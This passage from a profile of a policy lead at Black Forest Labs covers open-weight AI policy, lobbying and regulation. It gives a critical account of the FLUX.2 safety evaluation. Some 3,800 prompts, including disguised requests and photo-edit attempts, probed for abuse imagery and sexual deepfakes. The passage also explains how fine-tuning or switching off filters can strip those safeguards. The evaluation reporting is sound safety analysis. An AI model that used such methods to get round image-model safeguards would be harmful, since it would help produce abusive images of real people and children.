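Nobel and colleagues also doubted that open weights bring as much competition as open-source software did. A programmer with a program's source code can rebuild it and take it in a new direction, while someone with only a model's weights can adjust the model but can't retrain it from scratch without the original data. An outside engineer could not have used Llama 2 to build a rival to Llama 3, so Meta kept control of what came next. Meta's licence also required companies with over 700 million monthly users to ask permission.

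The missing training data also limits accountability. Outsiders can find a bias by testing the model, but they can often only guess where it came from and may have to ask the original developer for a lasting fix. Brooks mentions restrictive licences in the essay but does not address withheld training data. In 2023 he had told Senator Tillis that developers might reasonably keep that data closed.

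*Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) rejects the idea that open models break up oligopolies and argues that they should meet the same legal standards as closed ones, with a narrow exception for genuine non-commercial research. Brooks partly agrees, since his proposed evaluations would bind both kinds of developer. He and Atkinson disagree about rules that demand continuing control over a model. Atkinson would apply them to open developers too, whereas Brooks thinks they favour closed companies from the start.

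Brooks had warned that Chinese developers would fill the gap if American companies held back, and later events support him. On 13 June 2026, the day after the American export controls on the Anthropic models, the Chinese company Zhipu released the open-weight GLM 5.2. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts it within one percentage point of leading American models at roughly a fifth of the cost. The release also weakens his forecast of feudalism, because users had a capable open alternative even though the leading American companies kept their best models closed.

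## What does he do at Black Forest Labs?

Black Forest Labs develops FLUX, a family of AI models that generate and edit images. Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and several colleagues founded the company in 2024 in Freiburg, in south-west Germany. According to *From The Forest to The Stratosphere*, an article from Germany's trade and investment agency, GTAI, Rombach and Blattmann helped invent the technique behind Stable Diffusion at German universities and then worked on the model at Stability AI. Brooks had first contacted the Stable Diffusion team during the 2022 dispute over export controls, so he was joining people he already knew.

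The company is small but well funded. It had 90 people in June 2026, according to Black Forest Labs' *Our co-founder and CEO urges G7 leaders to back open innovation* (2026), the text of a speech Rombach gave that month. Investors had valued it at $3.25 billion six months earlier.

Black Forest Labs publishes the weights of some FLUX models and keeps others closed, selling access through an API. This resembles the "poor cousin" approach that Brooks criticised while at Harvard, though here the open models may not lag far behind the closed ones. On 15 October, the company's *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced an open model that had beaten FLUX.2 pro, a closed model from the previous generation, in internal tests.

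Brooks joined Black Forest Labs after August 2025 and probably by the spring of 2026, but no published source gives his starting date. His biography in AI Frontiers on 31 August 2025 mentioned only Harvard and Stability AI. In the interview with a16z, the host said he had "recently joined in a full-time role". The interview is undated, but the speakers discuss test results that Black Forest Labs published on 24 February 2026. He may have advised the company before he joined full-time.

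### The job

Brooks told a16z that he leads public policy and much of what the company calls "model assurance", or checking its claims about its models' risks. The host noted that the company had no policy team a year earlier. Adam Chen, who heads the legal team, said that early contact with regulators kept the company from looking like "some strange random lab operating out of the middle of Germany".

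Four people do the legal work, and the policy team is even smaller. Brooks counted about 1,800 state and federal bills on AI in the United States in one year, along with hundreds of pages of the EU's AI Act and its codes of practice. He said he looks for proposals that would stop researchers from sharing models or developers from building on them, and leaves most of the rest alone. He had no interest in photo opportunities or "generating PDFs".

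Combining the two roles gives him test data about the product he is defending, which many lobbyists lack. It also creates a conflict of interest, because he is responsible for checking the same safety claims he uses to persuade lawmakers and so has a reason to prefer tests that the company will pass.

### The FLUX.2 safety tests

Chen credited Brooks with much of the work of deciding what to test and how. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes the main public result, an evaluation of FLUX.2. The company hired an outside firm, Cinder, to test five open models before their release. Cinder looked for child sexual abuse imagery and sexual deepfakes, which are fake intimate images of real people who have not consented.

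Brooks said the model's safeguards should handle these risks because recognising them takes little context. Other content is harder to judge within the model. Chen gave the example of violence, which a video game studio may want but a publisher of children's stories will not. The company therefore tries to remove what is clearly illegal and leaves customers to set stricter rules for their products.

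The evaluation used about 3,800 prompts. Some were open requests for prohibited images, some were disguised requests, and others were attempts to get the model to alter an uploaded picture of a person. Human reviewers classified the results. Cinder tested early, intermediate and final versions of the models so the company could see what each round of safety training had achieved. It also ran the same tests on leading open models from other developers, including some that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had built or funded.

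Black Forest Labs reported that its five models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as the other popular open models. Training to suppress abusive output, done after the main training, had cut vulnerabilities by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier versions. The small klein models, which people are most likely to run on their own computers, had the fewest.

Black Forest Labs described its child-safety measures and published results for them, including a comparison that a competitor could try to repeat, which is more than many developers offer. The researcher Ana-Maria Cretu told CISPA, a German cybersecurity research centre, that many companies publicly support child-safety recommendations without disclosing which measures they use or how well these work.

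Still, the headline figures are relative. "Ten times fewer" could mean that one prompt in 20 succeeded or one in 1,000, depending on how badly the other models did. A 77 percent reduction leaves almost a quarter of the original vulnerabilities in place. Although Cinder is an outside firm, Black Forest Labs paid for the tests, chose their focus and published the results.

The most serious gap is that the evaluation could not directly measure how well the company's safeguards would survive further training, as the company acknowledged. People can train an open model on new images and share the change as a small add-on file. The company expected that undoing the safeguards would take more skill, data and computing power than with other models, but it had no test result to show that. Removing harmful pictures from the original training data is a weak defence against further training, because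 someone who has the weights can teach the model what the developer left out.

The company's other safeguards also depend on the user's cooperation. Cinder found that standard moderation filters could remove nearly all the remaining vulnerabilities, but anyone running the model at home can leave the filters off. The licences for the company's most capable open models require filters and forbid unlawful use. But the company released two of the smaller FLUX.2 models under Apache 2.0, a common software licence with no such conditions.

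Brooks told a16z that the results show a developer "can be both open and responsible at the same time". They do show that a developer can make an open model much harder to misuse as released. It is less certain that this reduces total abuse, since the same tests showed that other companies' downloadable models are much more vulnerable. An offender who has trouble misusing FLUX can switch to one of those.

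Brooks drew a different lesson from the comparison, arguing that if all open models came from one company or country, they would carry its values, design choices and vulnerabilities. He said some Chinese teams were not adopting many of the available safeguards. In his Harvard writing he had worried mainly about political censorship in Chinese models, but at Black Forest Labs he could add a safety argument supported by numbers.

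### What he wants from lawmakers

Brooks's general position had changed little since Harvard. He believed governments should first find the gaps in existing law and use restrictions only as a last resort. He thought lawmakers turned too early to licences for model developers, export controls on model weights, and what he called "fairly exotic liability proposals".

He gave sexual deepfakes as an example of a gap in the law. The United States did not make it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent until 2025, although this was one of the AI harms that worried families most. Congress could close that gap without restricting the release of any model. But a criminal law does little for a victim whose abuser is anonymous or abroad, which is one reason lawmakers also look at the tools used to make the images.

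Brooks said many transparency proposals were "trending in the right direction", though the details could burden startups more than large companies. He objected to rules that set a fixed limit on acceptable risk, saying they compared "apples to oranges". The developer of a closed model can meet such a limit with filters on its own service, but the developer of an open model has to meet it with the weights alone.

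Brooks cited California as an example of progress. SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Brooks thought California was right to move from SB 1047's liability for developers to SB 53's focus on disclosure, though he said he was not endorsing either bill.

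A good reply to his objection about fixed limits is that an open model anyone can run without filters carries more risk than an equally capable closed one, so its developer will find a rule about risk harder to meet. Brooks would instead manage the remaining risk through platforms, applications and the police. But he did not say in the interview what should happen if a developer discloses a bad test result and releases the model anyway. In his 2025 essay, he had at least accepted that governments might require frontier developers to undergo outside evaluations and document their release decisions.

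His employer also has little to lose from his support for SB 53. The law's main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models on a very large scale, so they probably don't apply to Black Forest Labs.

The company does face disclosure duties in Europe, where the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. AIAL's *FLUX.3* (2026), an assessment by an AI accountability research group in Dublin, scored the company's summary for its newest models that August. It gave the document itself 93 out of 100 for transparency, but the general information section only 67, with 37 for clarity. A separate page, Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026), describes a "proprietary mix" that includes privately acquired data, synthetic data and data from users. An artist can learn little from these categories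 about whether a particular picture is included, which was the complaint Stability AI's critics made to the Senate in 2023.

Brooks again conceded that people can modify open models and that a developer can't easily withdraw them. He said there would "always" be a residual risk, and that visual AI gives "meaningful" extra help to people who misuse it. This is a stronger concession than the "negligible advantages" he allowed in his 2025 essay, although there he was writing about the most advanced models in general.

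Brooks made these arguments in a friendly interview. a16z is an investor in Black Forest Labs and took part in its first funding round (Midha, Mascorro and colleagues, 2024, *Investing in Black Forest Labs*). The host, Matt Perault, promotes a16z's "Little Tech" agenda, which holds that lawmakers hear too much from large technology companies and too little from startups. He praised Black Forest Labs' safety data and did not ask about modification tests. The interview is good evidence of what Brooks thinks, but Perault did not challenge his views much.

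### Rules and campaigns in 2026

Rombach made a similar case to the G7 leaders in June, telling them that open models let businesses build their own AI systems "rather than renting them from a handful of companies". This is close to the language of Brooks's essay on digital feudalism, but it is unclear whether Brooks helped to write the speech. Like Brooks, Rombach conceded the risk of misuse. He asked for safety tools, evaluation standards and targeted regulation, and welcomed American, European and British action against sexual deepfakes.

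On 24 July the company and 24 other organisations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The Trump administration had been considering limits on open-weight models, according to Masnick (2026) in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*. The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". They argued that people who defend computer systems need models as capable as those attackers use.

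OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the original signatories. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, pointed out that these leading developers of closed models had the most to gain from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed within days, Masnick reported, but Anthropic did not. The signatories had commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models, and Black Forest Labs and Andreessen Horowitz profit if open models succeed. Only organisations signed the letter, so it is evidence of Black Forest Labs' position and only indirectly of Brooks's.

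The European Union has meanwhile gone beyond disclosure by amending the AI Act to ban systems designed to produce sexual images of people without their consent, known as "nudifiers", or child sexual abuse imagery. The European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban. The member states' governments and the European Parliament each added a version during the negotiations, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

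The ban can also apply to general-purpose image models. According to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a guide to the changes by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the ban covers any system for which such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate" safety measures. Companies had to comply by 2 December 2026.

Brooks had attacked a similar standard in SB 1047 as vague. Here the harm is much narrower, and his company can cite test results to argue that its safeguards are adequate. It is harder to say how far the developer of an open model is responsible for copies that other people have altered. That question matters more as the models get easier to run. Black Forest Labs says FLUX 3 Image Klein works on a consumer graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. The company also offers a version of it built for further training.
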